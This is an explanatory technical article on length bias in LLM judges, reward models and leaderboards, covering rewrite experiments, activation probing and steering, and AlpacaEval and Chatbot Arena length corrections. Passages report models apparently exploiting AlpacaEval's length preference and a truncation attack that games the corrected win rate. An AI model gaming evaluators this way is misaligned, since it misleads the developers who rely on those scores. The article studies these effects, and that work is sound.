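$$\text{ATE} + \mathbb{E}[g(X,\tilde{\xi}_{\text{long}})] - \mathbb{E}[g(X,\tilde{\xi}_{\text{short}})]$$

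The estimate combines the effect of length with the effect of whatever this rewriter tends to add when it lengthens an answer and remove when it shortens one. This combined effect may be more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model can raise its score by writing longer answers in the usual way. But a positive estimate doesn't establish length bias in the sense of a preference for longer answers with the same content.

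If the added content is good, the estimate of the evaluator's preference for length will be too high, so a result close to zero is fairly strong evidence against a large preference. But the added content may also be tedious or wrong. If an evaluator gives 0.5 points for the extra words and takes off 0.5 for the tedium, the estimate will also be zero.

### Comparing the results with human choices

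Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE's double rewrite to compare evaluators with people. They had GPT-4o answer 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o lengthened each answer, then shortened the result, with instructions each time to change nothing else. Four reward models scored both rewrites. Three people read each pair, chose the better version or called a tie, and explained their choice. The majority vote decided the human preference.

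The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs on average, and people preferred it in 33.7%. With about 100 questions, each figure has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, so the reward models' preference is only just distinguishable from the 50% expected of an evaluator with no length preference. The gap between the models and people is too large to be due to chance.

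This is compatible with the small effects that Reber and colleagues found. If the differences in score follow a normal distribution, an evaluator that prefers the longer version 60.1% of the time scores it about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on average. Bharadwaj and colleagues also started every pair from a model's ordinary answer and lengthened it first, so their result is closer to an ATU than to an average over short and long answers. GPT-4o wrote the originals, which were tidier than answers from Reddit and left less for the rewriting to fix.

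The human figure is more surprising, because users of Scale AI's leaderboard mostly chose the longer answer. The participants and tasks differed, and so did the reason for the extra length. In ordinary conversations, an answer may be longer because it contains more useful information. Here GPT-4o had to lengthen an answer it had already written to be as helpful as possible, so the additions may have had little value. If so, people value the useful information that usually comes with length more than length itself, and the reward models did not distinguish between the two.

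The two answers in a pair can still differ in content. Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of a lengthened answer contains new advice about how long to exercise, so some readers could reasonably have preferred it. People also agreed less about length than about any of the other four features in the study, such as jargon and vagueness. Agreement averaged 71.9% across the 89 pairs with a clear majority. A two-to-one vote counts as 67% and a unanimous one as 100%, so most of the decisions were two to one.

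### Baselines and stricter edits

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that every edit to a text combines the intended change with incidental changes in wording, so researchers should compare its effect with that of a harmless edit. The model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased a sentence. Without the second figure, the first would have looked like sensitivity to gender.

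Random changes in a judge's scores after any rewrite affect reversal rates, such as those in *Auditing the Judge*, more than they affect RATE. The judge will often reverse its verdict, but the random changes will cancel out in RATE's average.

For a fair baseline, Yang and colleagues have a model paraphrase about the same fraction of the text as the targeted edit changed. When they applied this method to an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect larger than the baseline. It still detected a clear gender bias when models predicted people's occupations from short biographies. Length is harder to match. A paraphrase can replace as many words as a lengthening edit does, but if it also adds 46 words to a 71-word answer, it changes the length being tested and can't serve as a baseline.

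Two other remedies come from the literature on causal inference. One is to make the edit in different ways and check that the effect stays the same. For length, that could mean using several rewriting models, or separate instructions to restate, to give examples and to add facts. If the estimates differ, there is no single effect of length to report.

The other approach is to specify the edit more precisely. Bharadwaj and colleagues' instruction to change nothing else leaves the model to decide what counts as a change. *VoirDire* (2026), a study of how to combine verdicts from several judges, tells its rewriter to remove only redundancy and filler, to keep "every fact, number, name and claim", and to add nothing. It also accepts a rewrite only if it passes checks, which can include limits on its length and on how many words it shares with the original. This comes much closer to changing the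 length while keeping the content fixed.

The stricter instruction limits the experiment to answers that were padded to begin with, because an answer with no filler can't get shorter without losing facts. The effect of length may be different for other answers. Word overlap is also a weak test of whether a rewrite kept the meaning. If a rewrite of the egg answer gave seven minutes for a firm yolk instead of eleven, nearly every word would still match.

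*RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to make edits smaller by finding the part of the answer that shows the attribute and telling the rewriter to make the change there. Two language models grade each rewrite from 1 to 10 on whether it changes the attribute and preserves the rest. Targeted editing suits an attribute like jargon, which appears in particular phrases, better than length, which is a property of the whole answer. For length, counting the facts in the two versions that RATE compares would be more informative. If the longer version regularly contains more facts, the second rewrite hasn't removed the effect of content.

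## What do a model's internal activations reveal about its use of length?

Researchers who have an evaluator's weights can change its activations to test whether it uses length as an internal cue, which they can't learn by rewriting answers. They have to show that the evaluator relies on a length-related vector when it scores ordinary answers. Reading an answer's length from the activations isn't enough, even if adding the vector also changes the score.

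A toy version of evaluator A, which gives 2 marks for each correct point and ignores length, illustrates the difference. Suppose its activations are just two numbers: the answer's length in hundreds of words, and its number of correct points. Anyone can read the length from the first number, although that number never affects the score. Now suppose a researcher estimates a "length direction" by subtracting the activations for a 100-word answer with 2 correct points from those for a 200-word answer with 4:

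$$(2, 4) - (1, 2) = (1, 2)$$

Adding this vector to the short answer's activations raises its score from 4 to 8, because the vector represents two more correct points as well as 100 more words. If the researcher had padded the short answer without adding any points, the difference would have been $(1, 0)$, and adding it would have left the score at 4.

Real activations are much harder to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024 used in several of these studies, has 4,096 activations per token in each of its 32 layers, and none is labeled with what it represents.

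### Reading length from the activations

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. Fein and colleagues trained probes on the last layer of reward models to distinguish verbose maths solutions from concise ones. They report the AUC, which is the probability that the probe ranks a random verbose solution above a random concise one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing a single direction from the activations lowered the AUC from 0.996 to 0.509 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but only from 1.000 to 0.770 for the much smaller Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, so the smaller model must represent the difference along more than one direction.

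The verbose solutions were nearly three times as long as the concise ones, so it would be surprising if the activations didn't reflect the difference. The probes may also have relied on the added explanation.

Sparse autoencoders find readable properties in a model's activations without anyone specifying those properties in advance. These networks learn to express activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared features between the replies that people chose and those they rejected in 1,000 preference examples. Some of the features that differed most seemed to track only length. They correlated much more closely with the difference in length between the two replies than the features that seemed relevant to people's preferences did.

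Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, found a similar problem in Llama-3.1-8B. A small set of features separated high-reward reasoning from low-reward reasoning well. But three visible properties of the text (its length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether there was a boxed final answer) separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.70 without any activations. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the others. The features therefore seem to have tracked mainly whether a solution was finished. An unfinished solution deserves a lower reward, so a feature that appears to track length or quality may instead track completeness.

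### Where a preference for long options appears

*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) tested vision-language models, which read images as well as text. The models had to match a photograph, such as one of a bird, to one of four descriptions. GPT-4o wrote long and short versions of the descriptions. The short ones were about half as long and mentioned only two or three visible features. On birds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose correctly 64.9% of the time when all four descriptions were long. Its accuracy fell to 26.6% when only the correct description was short, and rose to 93.4% when only the correct one was long.

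The researchers used a method called the logit lens to find where in the network this preference appears. A language model's activations pass through a series of layers, and an output layer turns the final ones into probabilities for the next token, which here is the letter of an option. The logit lens applies that output layer to the activations from an earlier layer, as though the model had to answer at that point. For 200 questions where only the correct description was short, the researchers tracked

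$$\Delta_\ell = P_\ell(\text{long wrong option}) - P_\ell(\text{short correct option})$$

at each layer $\ell$, using the longest of the three wrong options. The average was zero or slightly negative in the early layers and became consistently positive from layer 14, about halfway through the network. For the median question, the model's choice stopped changing at layer 24.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues conclude that late layers override visual evidence that the early layers contain. But the logit lens is correlational, because it decodes activations through the output layer without changing them to test their effect. The long descriptions also gave more detail, so the preference could be for detail rather than length. Every wrong option in this test was long, so every mistake counted as a choice of the longer option. Random guessing would produce such a mistake 75% of the time, and Qwen made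 one on 144 of the 200 questions (72%).

Another of their experiments suggests that the early layers had not yet identified the bird. The researchers had the model use its early layers' choice when that choice was shorter than the final one. Accuracy rose from 26.6% to 45.5% when only the correct option was short, but fell from 93.4% to 24.7% when only the correct option was long. Suppose the early layers were just guessing among the four options. In the first case, a quarter of the 73.4% of questions that the model got wrong would become right, for an accuracy of

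$$26.6 + 0.25 \times 73.4 = 45.0\%$$

In the second case, only a quarter of its correct answers would remain correct, for an accuracy of 23.4%. Both figures are close to the actual results. So the model may not have had a correct early answer for the long options to override.

The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both now dated, on the same bird questions, and the results suggest that detail matters as well as length.

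| Model | All four short | Only the correct one short | Only the correct one long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.5% | 54.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 45.2% | 92.8% |

Lengthening the three wrong options didn't change Claude's accuracy, but lengthening the correct one raised it by 25.5 points. We would expect this from a model that checks the details against the photograph, since extra details help only if they match. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by almost 18 points when the wrong options were longer, so it seems to have favored options for their length or for details that didn't match the image.

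### Steering a judge

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate directions in a judge's activations that are associated with seven biases, then change the activations along those directions. Their main judge is Llama-3.1-8B, which scores answers from 1 to 10.

Xu and colleagues began with 4,500 answers to questions from nine benchmarks and made matched versions of each. For most of the biases, they added a note or label, such as a statement that most reviewers disliked the answer. For length, a language model either added a few explanatory or transitional phrases or made the answer terser. In their example, a 28-word answer grows to 44 words in one version and shrinks to 19 in the other. The short version keeps the conclusion but drops "typically" and "therefore", so it loses a qualification and a logical connection. People who compared 250 edited answers with the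 originals rated them almost equal in overall quality, at 2.94 on a scale where 3 means no difference. Xu and colleagues don't give separate ratings for longer and shorter versions.

Slight lengthening raised the judge's average score by 0.16 points overall, and by 0.04 to 0.32 points depending on the benchmark. The terser rewrite lowered it by 0.60 points overall. Both edits had their largest effect on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and their smallest on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

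Shortening doesn't necessarily matter more than lengthening, because each version is a single rewrite and rewriting can itself change the score. Suppose any rewrite costs $c$ points, and the two edits change length by amounts worth $g$ points in opposite directions. Then

$$g - c = 0.16 \quad\text{and}\quad -g - c = -0.60$$

which gives $g = 0.38$ and $c = 0.22$. In that case, the judge would respond equally to both changes in length, and the apparent asymmetry would come from the rewriting. The two edits need not have been the same size, so this is only one possible explanation.

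To estimate each direction, Xu and colleagues recorded the judge's activations at the last token before it wrote its score. They subtracted the activations for the original answer from those for the edited one:

$$\Delta h_l(x) = h_l(x_{\text{edited}}) - h_l(x_{\text{original}})$$

where $l$ is the layer. They used only pairs in which the score had moved by at least 2 points in the expected direction. They then summarised the differences as one vector $v_l$ of length 1, for example by taking the direction along which the differences varied most. Other estimates came from classifiers that separated the activations for original answers from those for the most strongly affected edited answers.

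Steering adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at one layer, and the rest of the network then runs as usual:

$$h'_l = h_l + \alpha v_l$$

The researchers used a positive $\alpha$ to try to make the judge score an original answer as if it were an edited one, and a negative $\alpha$ to try to restore an edited answer's original score. They searched for the strength that moved scores the most while keeping at least 93% of the outputs valid scores and preserving the ranking of answers at least as well as a comparable text edit did.

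They steered in both directions for only three biases, none of which was verbosity. An appendix reports steering for verbosity in one direction only, using the vector for the terser rewrite to lower the scores of original answers. They did not steer with a vector for lengthened answers.

The table gives the best result for each edit. Each shift is the average distance, in points on the ten-point scale, that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The last column gives the share of the edit's effect that reverse steering removed.

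| Edit | Shift from the text edit | Shift from steering | Random direction | Other biases' directions | Removed by reverse steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note that reviewers disliked the answer | 1.66 | 3.43 | 0.31 | 1.38 | 61% |
| Markers for missing citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 62% |
| Note that nobody has reviewed the answer | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 52% |
| Terser rewrite | 0.61 | 1.46 | 0.19 | Not tested | Not tested |

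### What the controls rule out

Random directions of the same strength, applied at the same layers, moved scores far less than the estimated ones, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance of that size. This test is fairly easy to pass, though, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction, including the one that determines the score. A vector that simply lowered scores, whatever the response's length, would also move them much more than a random one.

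The swap control tests this possibility by steering with the vector for a different bias. For the three biases in the table that had this control, the swapped vectors produced 40% to 45% of the original shift. The vectors therefore seem to share a component, perhaps a general tendency towards low scores, and also to have one specific to each bias. Without a swap test for verbosity, we can't tell how much of its 1.46-point shift is specific to terse answers.

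The choice of pairs makes this gap more important. The terser rewrite lowered scores by only 0.60 on average, so most pairs probably didn't reach the 2-point threshold. The direction comes from the answers whose scores fell the most, and shortening may also have removed something useful from those answers. The toy evaluator would have the same problem if a researcher used only the cuts that removed correct points.

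The largest verbosity shift also came from steering at the last layer, at a strength of 53. No later layers process the change, so the vector may lower the score directly rather than by acting on a representation of length. A different estimate of the direction, applied at layer 18 with a strength of 8.5, lowered scores by 1.12 points, which is better evidence that the direction affects the judge's later computation. But both shifts were larger than the 0.61-point shift from actually shortening the text.

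Xu and colleagues describe their directions as sufficient to change scores, but say they have not shown that the judge normally uses these directions when scoring.

They also used the directions to predict when an edit would lower an answer's score by at least one point. A simple classifier using the activations along these directions had an AUC of 0.82 on three benchmarks held out of its training. GPT-4o-mini, used as a text-based detector without training for the task, had an AUC of 0.62 on those benchmarks and 0.63 on the whole test set.

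This result pools all seven biases, without a separate figure for verbosity. Besides its training, the classifier had the advantage of reading activations from just before the judge wrote its score, when the late layers had probably largely determined the score. It could therefore do well partly by detecting that a low score was coming, without identifying the reason.

### Directions in reward models

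A reward model's last step is usually simple enough to write out. It multiplies the final activations $h$ by fixed weights $w$ and adds a constant:

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Adding $\alpha v$ to the final activations therefore changes the reward by exactly $\alpha\, w \cdot v$. Steering at this point adds no new information, because the change can be calculated directly from $v$ and $w$.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents software for studying reward models in this way. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the verbosity direction had a cosine of 0.323 with $w$, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Each unit of steering along it raised the reward by 0.911. Steering along each of the five other directions tested also raised the reward, including confidence (+0.766) and hedging (+0.711), which are near opposites. The verbosity result is therefore weak evidence of a preference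 for verbosity itself, since all six directions may share something that raises the reward, such as being typical of a good answer. All six effects were between 2.8 and 3.0 times the corresponding cosine, as the formula predicts for steering just before the last step.

In Nadaf's test with actual text, the same reward model scored longer answers 1.13 standard deviations lower, the opposite direction from the steering result. The test had only three pairs, so it is very weak evidence, but it does show that a positive result from steering need not mean that longer answers score higher. In ArmoRM, the other model Nadaf tested, verbosity had almost no effect in either test.

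A related experiment shows that the location of a signal is a poor guide to its importance. Nadaf measured how much each part of the network contributed directly to the reward, then used activation patching, which replaces one part's activations with those from another answer and measures the change. In one helpfulness comparison in the Skywork model, the last layers made the largest direct contributions, but patching the first layers had the largest effects. Across three such comparisons, rankings by the two measures had an average correlation of −0.26. Each comparison used a single pair of answers and none concerned length, but the same could be true of length.

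Removing a direction can provide better evidence of normal use than adding one, because it acts on something the model has computed for itself. Fein and colleagues' removal of the average difference between verbose and concise solutions works this way. With that difference scaled to a vector $p$ of length 1, the remaining activations are

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The table shows what this did to the accuracy gaps between verbose and concise solutions reported earlier.

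| Reward model | Verbose minus concise, before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 points | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 |

The gap shrank in every model, and accuracy on the concise solutions changed by less than a point except in DeBERTa, where it fell by 3.7 points. This still doesn't show that $p$ represents length. If the verbose and concise solutions differ on average by $c\,p$, removing $p$ leaves an average difference of

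$$c\,p - c\,(p \cdot p)\,p = 0$$

With a linear last step, the two groups must then receive the same average reward in the sample used to calculate $p$, whether they differed in length, explanation or politeness. The removal shows that the reward depended on the overall difference between the two kinds of solution, which was already clear from the scores.

Applying the same vector to different material is more informative. On the broader RewardBench2, removing the vector reduced DeBERTa's correlation between length and reward from 0.611 to 0.067. The vector must therefore capture something that accompanies length in other kinds of writing, though this could still be the amount of explanation rather than length itself. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441, which makes sense if the vector encoded a penalty for verbosity.

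### Separating length from information

A better test would vary length and information separately. A researcher could write four versions of each answer, combining 100 or 200 words with 2 or 4 correct points. Comparing versions with the same points but different lengths would give a length direction, and comparing versions with the same length but different numbers of points would give an information direction. The length direction should also work on kinds of padding that weren't used to find it. If a direction found using restatements fails on filler, it represents restatement rather than length.

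The next step is to measure how much of the premium for padding depends on each direction. Take the activations for a padded answer and set only their length component to its value for the short answer:

$$h' = h_{\text{long}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{short}} - v \cdot h_{\text{long}})\,v$$

where $v$ is the length direction, scaled to length 1. This makes a change of the size that the padding produced, so there is no need to choose a strength. If the short answer scores 6.0, the padded one 7.0 and the padded one with its length component restored 6.2, then the length component accounts for 80% of the premium. Repeating the procedure with the information direction would distinguish several explanations.

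| Why padding raises the score | Restoring the length component | Restoring the information component |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator rewards length directly | Removes the premium | Leaves the premium |
| The evaluator takes length as a sign of information | Removes it only in layers before that inference | Removes the premium |
| The evaluator rewards something else, such as a courteous tone | Leaves the premium | Leaves the premium |

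The second explanation is particularly hard to test with scores alone, because an evaluator that mistakes length for information would reward padding just as one that values length for its own sake would. But in the evaluator that mistakes length for information, padding would also move activations along the information direction, even though it adds no new points.

The test needs the same kinds of control as Xu and colleagues' experiment, including swapped directions. It also needs a check that the evaluator still rewards extra correct points after the length component has been restored. Path patching could then trace the route by which length affects the score. It replaces only the signal that one part of the network sends to another, such as from a part that tracks length to one that estimates information. If blocking that route removes the extra score that ordinary padded answers receive,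 the evaluator normally uses that route. None of the studies described here has applied path patching to length.

Such a test requires access to the evaluator's weights. As Nadaf points out, outsiders can't examine the proprietary reward models that leading AI companies use in training, so they have to test those models with edited answers.

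## How do leaderboards control for length?

Leaderboards control for length by estimating which model would win if both models' answers were equally long. This estimate doesn't show whether the judge or the voters respond to length. If two models always write 300 words, controlling for length won't change the win rate even if the judge strongly favours longer answers, because neither model benefits from that preference. Now suppose the judge scores answers only on their facts, and one model wins because its longer answers contain more correct facts. Controlling for length can lower that model's win rate, even though the judge has no length bias by the fixed-content standard.

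The AdapAlpaca benchmark of Hu and colleagues compares real answers of similar length, but most leaderboards use regression instead. They fit a formula that predicts the winner of each past comparison from the two models and the lengths of their answers, then use it to predict the results at equal length. Nobody has to rewrite or rejudge any answers, but the accuracy of the result depends on the formula.

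### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues published the best-known version in 2024. At the time, AlpacaEval used GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have since replaced, as both the baseline and the judge. The formula predicts the probability that the judge prefers model $m$ to the baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

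Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the model term is a difference in strengths.

In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them. The tanh function grows almost in proportion to small differences but levels off at 1, so extra length matters less once one answer is already much longer than the other. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ sets how strongly length affects the result for this pair of models.

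In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the $\psi$ values set how much that difficulty matters for each model. For example, the baseline might be much better at coding than at other tasks. Dubois and colleagues include this term to make the other estimates more precise.

To predict the result at equal length, they set $\ell_m = \ell_b$. The length term becomes zero, and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate:

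$$\text{win rate}_{\text{LC}} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

For a simple example, leave out the instruction term. Suppose the model term is −0.4, the length coefficient is 1.0, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since $\tanh(1) = 0.76$, the predicted win rates before and after control are

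$$\sigma(-0.4 + 0.76) = 59\% \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma(-0.4) = 40\%$$

The model currently wins most comparisons, but the formula predicts that it would lose most of them if the responses were equally long. Doubling the length gap to two standard deviations would raise the uncontrolled win rate only to 64%, and a third standard deviation would add less than one percentage point.

The corrected figure still behaves like an ordinary win rate, because every term in the formula changes sign when the two models swap places. The fitted formula can also predict the result between any two models on the leaderboard, even if the judge never compared them.

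Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of the instructions once, using all the models, and then fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the old ones. Each model's length coefficient therefore comes from comparing instructions where that model wrote much more than the baseline with instructions where it wrote only a little more, or less. If a model always wrote exactly 500 characters more than the baseline, the regression couldn't separate the model's strength from the effect of the extra length. If it always wrote more, but by varying amounts, the prediction for equal length would be an extrapolation.

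### What the correction changed

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models either to answer with as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information. The table shows the win rates with each prompt.

| Model | Concise | Verbose | Gap in points | Concise, controlled | Verbose, controlled | Gap in points, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
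| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.4 | 41.9% | 51.6% | 9.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 15.2 | 18.2% | 30.3% | 12.1 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 13.8 | 21.6% | 33.8% | 12.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 10.9 | 23.0% | 23.2% | 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 5.4 | 15.8% | 22.0% | 6.2 |

The correction shrank the gap between the concise and verbose prompts from 41 points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo and nearly eliminated it for Mixtral. For Claude 2.1, the gap fell only from 15 points to 12, and for GPT-3.5 it grew slightly. Dubois and colleagues measure the spread relative to a model's average win rate, and the correction roughly doubled that average for GPT-3.5. By their measure, sensitivity to the prompt fell from about 25% to 10% overall.

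A perfect correction might not remove the whole gap. A concise answer may leave out something useful, and a judge that evaluates content should then prefer the longer version. The table doesn't show how much of the remaining gap comes from content.

The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this improvement is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07).

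Chatbot Arena's main ranking did not control for length at the time, so it still included whatever preference its voters had for longer answers. Length-controlled AlpacaEval's closer match to that ranking therefore suggests that the original AlpacaEval rewarded length more than those voters did. It doesn't show that the length-controlled version measures quality without any influence from length.

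Correcting for length raised GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places. Its answers averaged 1,140 characters, against 2,049 for the baseline. A Mistral model from Snorkel AI averaged 2,616 characters, and its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The largest falls in rank were among open models trained on preference data. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited AlpacaEval's length bias, though it doesn't show whether their developers intended that.

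### Gaming the correction

A correction that raises the scores of short answers gives developers a new way to cheat. Suppose a developer keeps 40 of a model's answers that win 80% of the time and are about as long as the baseline's, and cuts the other 765 to a few characters so that they always lose. The raw win rate is about 4%. But nearly all the losses come from the very short answers, so the regression attributes them to length. If we ignore the instruction term, it predicts a win rate of about 80% at equal length.

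Dubois and colleagues tried this attack on GPT-4's answers. The raw win rate was 3.7%, and a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9%. They therefore added regularisation, which penalises large length coefficients in the regression. The regression then attributes more of the losses to low model strength, which still counts in the controlled win rate. The penalty reduced the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate, and had almost no effect on ordinary models.

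They also compared their method with two alternatives. One is the length-balanced win rate, which averages the model's win rate on instructions where it wrote more than the baseline and its win rate where it wrote less. If a model wins 60% of the 700 comparisons where its answer is longer and 40% of the 105 where it is shorter, its raw win rate is 57% and its length-balanced win rate is 50%. The length-balanced rate is imprecise because half of it depends on only 105 comparisons.

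The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length between the two models' answers. The result no longer behaves like a win rate, because swapping the two models doesn't necessarily turn 60% into 40%.

| Method | Points gained by truncating answers | Sensitivity to concise and verbose prompts | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
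| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-normalised | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |

Truncation works so well against the length-balanced win rate because a few good answers can count for half the score. In the example above, if the 40 intact answers were all slightly longer than the baseline's, their 80% win rate and the truncated answers' 0% would average to 40%. Length normalisation was the least vulnerable to truncation, but Dubois and colleagues chose the regression because it did better on the other two measures and was easier to interpret.

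### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced a similar correction for Chatbot Arena. LMSYS was the research group that ran the leaderboard, which later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Its method, style control, adds terms to the Bradley-Terry model for how the two answers differ in style:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

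The $\beta$ values are the models' strengths, and the ranking uses these alone. Each $z_k$ is the difference in one feature. The features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and passages in bold. For length, the difference is

$$\frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

rescaled so that differences in length, lists, headers and bold are comparable. Dividing by the total length makes the measure relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.

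AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, while Arena estimates a single coefficient for all models. Arena can therefore use every vote to estimate it, but its method assumes that voters treat extra length the same way whichever model wrote the response.

LMSYS fitted the regression with length, with formatting, and with both.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
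|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A coefficient of 0.249 means that, between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time. An answer with one standard deviation more lists wins about 51% of the time. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor. Leaving length out more than tripled the coefficient for lists, so much of the apparent preference for lists seems linked to length.

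The table below shows the effect on the ranks of some of the models, all of which are now out of date.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus rose eight places when LMSYS controlled only for formatting and two when it controlled only for length, even though length had by far the largest coefficient. A model's adjustment also depends on how much the length and formatting of its responses differ from those of competing models, and Opus may have used unusually little formatting. Ranks can also exaggerate these changes, because many models had similar ratings and a small shift could move one past several others.

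Other leaderboards have adopted the same approach. *SEAL Showdown*, from Scale AI, adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) applied Arena's regression to Arena-Hard, which uses a language model as the judge, and also found that length was the most influential style feature.

### Tone and emoji

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emoji and the tone of the answer to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and was told to ignore whether the subject was pleasant. Models with a cheerful tone, such as Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, which had a more neutral tone, rose.

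Length still had a coefficient of 0.238, more than five times the size of any other. Emoji had almost no effect once the regression included the other features. The largest coefficient for tone was −0.043, for negative answers, but very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests this is because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

### How stable is the length coefficient?

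The coefficient has varied more in other sets of votes. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained the same base model into an assistant, and people at a conference and online voted between the results. The agents then used the votes to improve their models, and people voted again. With the same features as Arena's original style control, the length coefficient was 0.169 in the first round and 0.394 in the second.

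In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, yet the 95% interval for the length coefficient included zero, running from −0.036 to 0.370. Longer answers also tend to have more lists and bold text, which had coefficients of 0.294 and 0.223. The regression used only 795 votes, too few to reliably separate the effects of features that usually occur together.

Even a large sample doesn't fully solve this problem. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. After they added measures of vocabulary and sentence structure to the regression, an answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for bold text and 16.8% for a measure of varied vocabulary.

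This doesn't necessarily mean that French voters care less about length than Arena's. Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference in length instead of the relative one, so the coefficients aren't directly comparable. One of their vocabulary measures, the share of different words in an answer, falls automatically as the answer gets longer, so it may have absorbed part of the association with length. Length had the largest coefficient before they added the language measures.

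The association was also stronger among shorter answers, where one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. Arena's relative measure partly accounts for this, because 100 extra tokens count for more when both answers are short.

### Is length a mediator or a confounder?

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator. LMSYS calls it a confounder, though it says the definition is partly a matter of interpretation. The two regressions are very similar, but the labels imply different things about the ranking without length control.

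Length is a mediator on Arena too, because the model affects the length of the answer, and the length may then affect the vote. Length would confound the effect of a model on the votes only if it influenced which model answers. It can't, because Arena normally picks the models at random before either has written anything.

The unadjusted ranking can therefore be a fair estimate of which model people prefer, including any preference that comes from its longer answers. Because length is a mediator, adjusting for it removes part of the model's own effect, and the adjusted ranking instead estimates which model people would prefer if the answers were equally long. If length were a confounder, the unadjusted ranking would be wrong and the adjustment would correct it.

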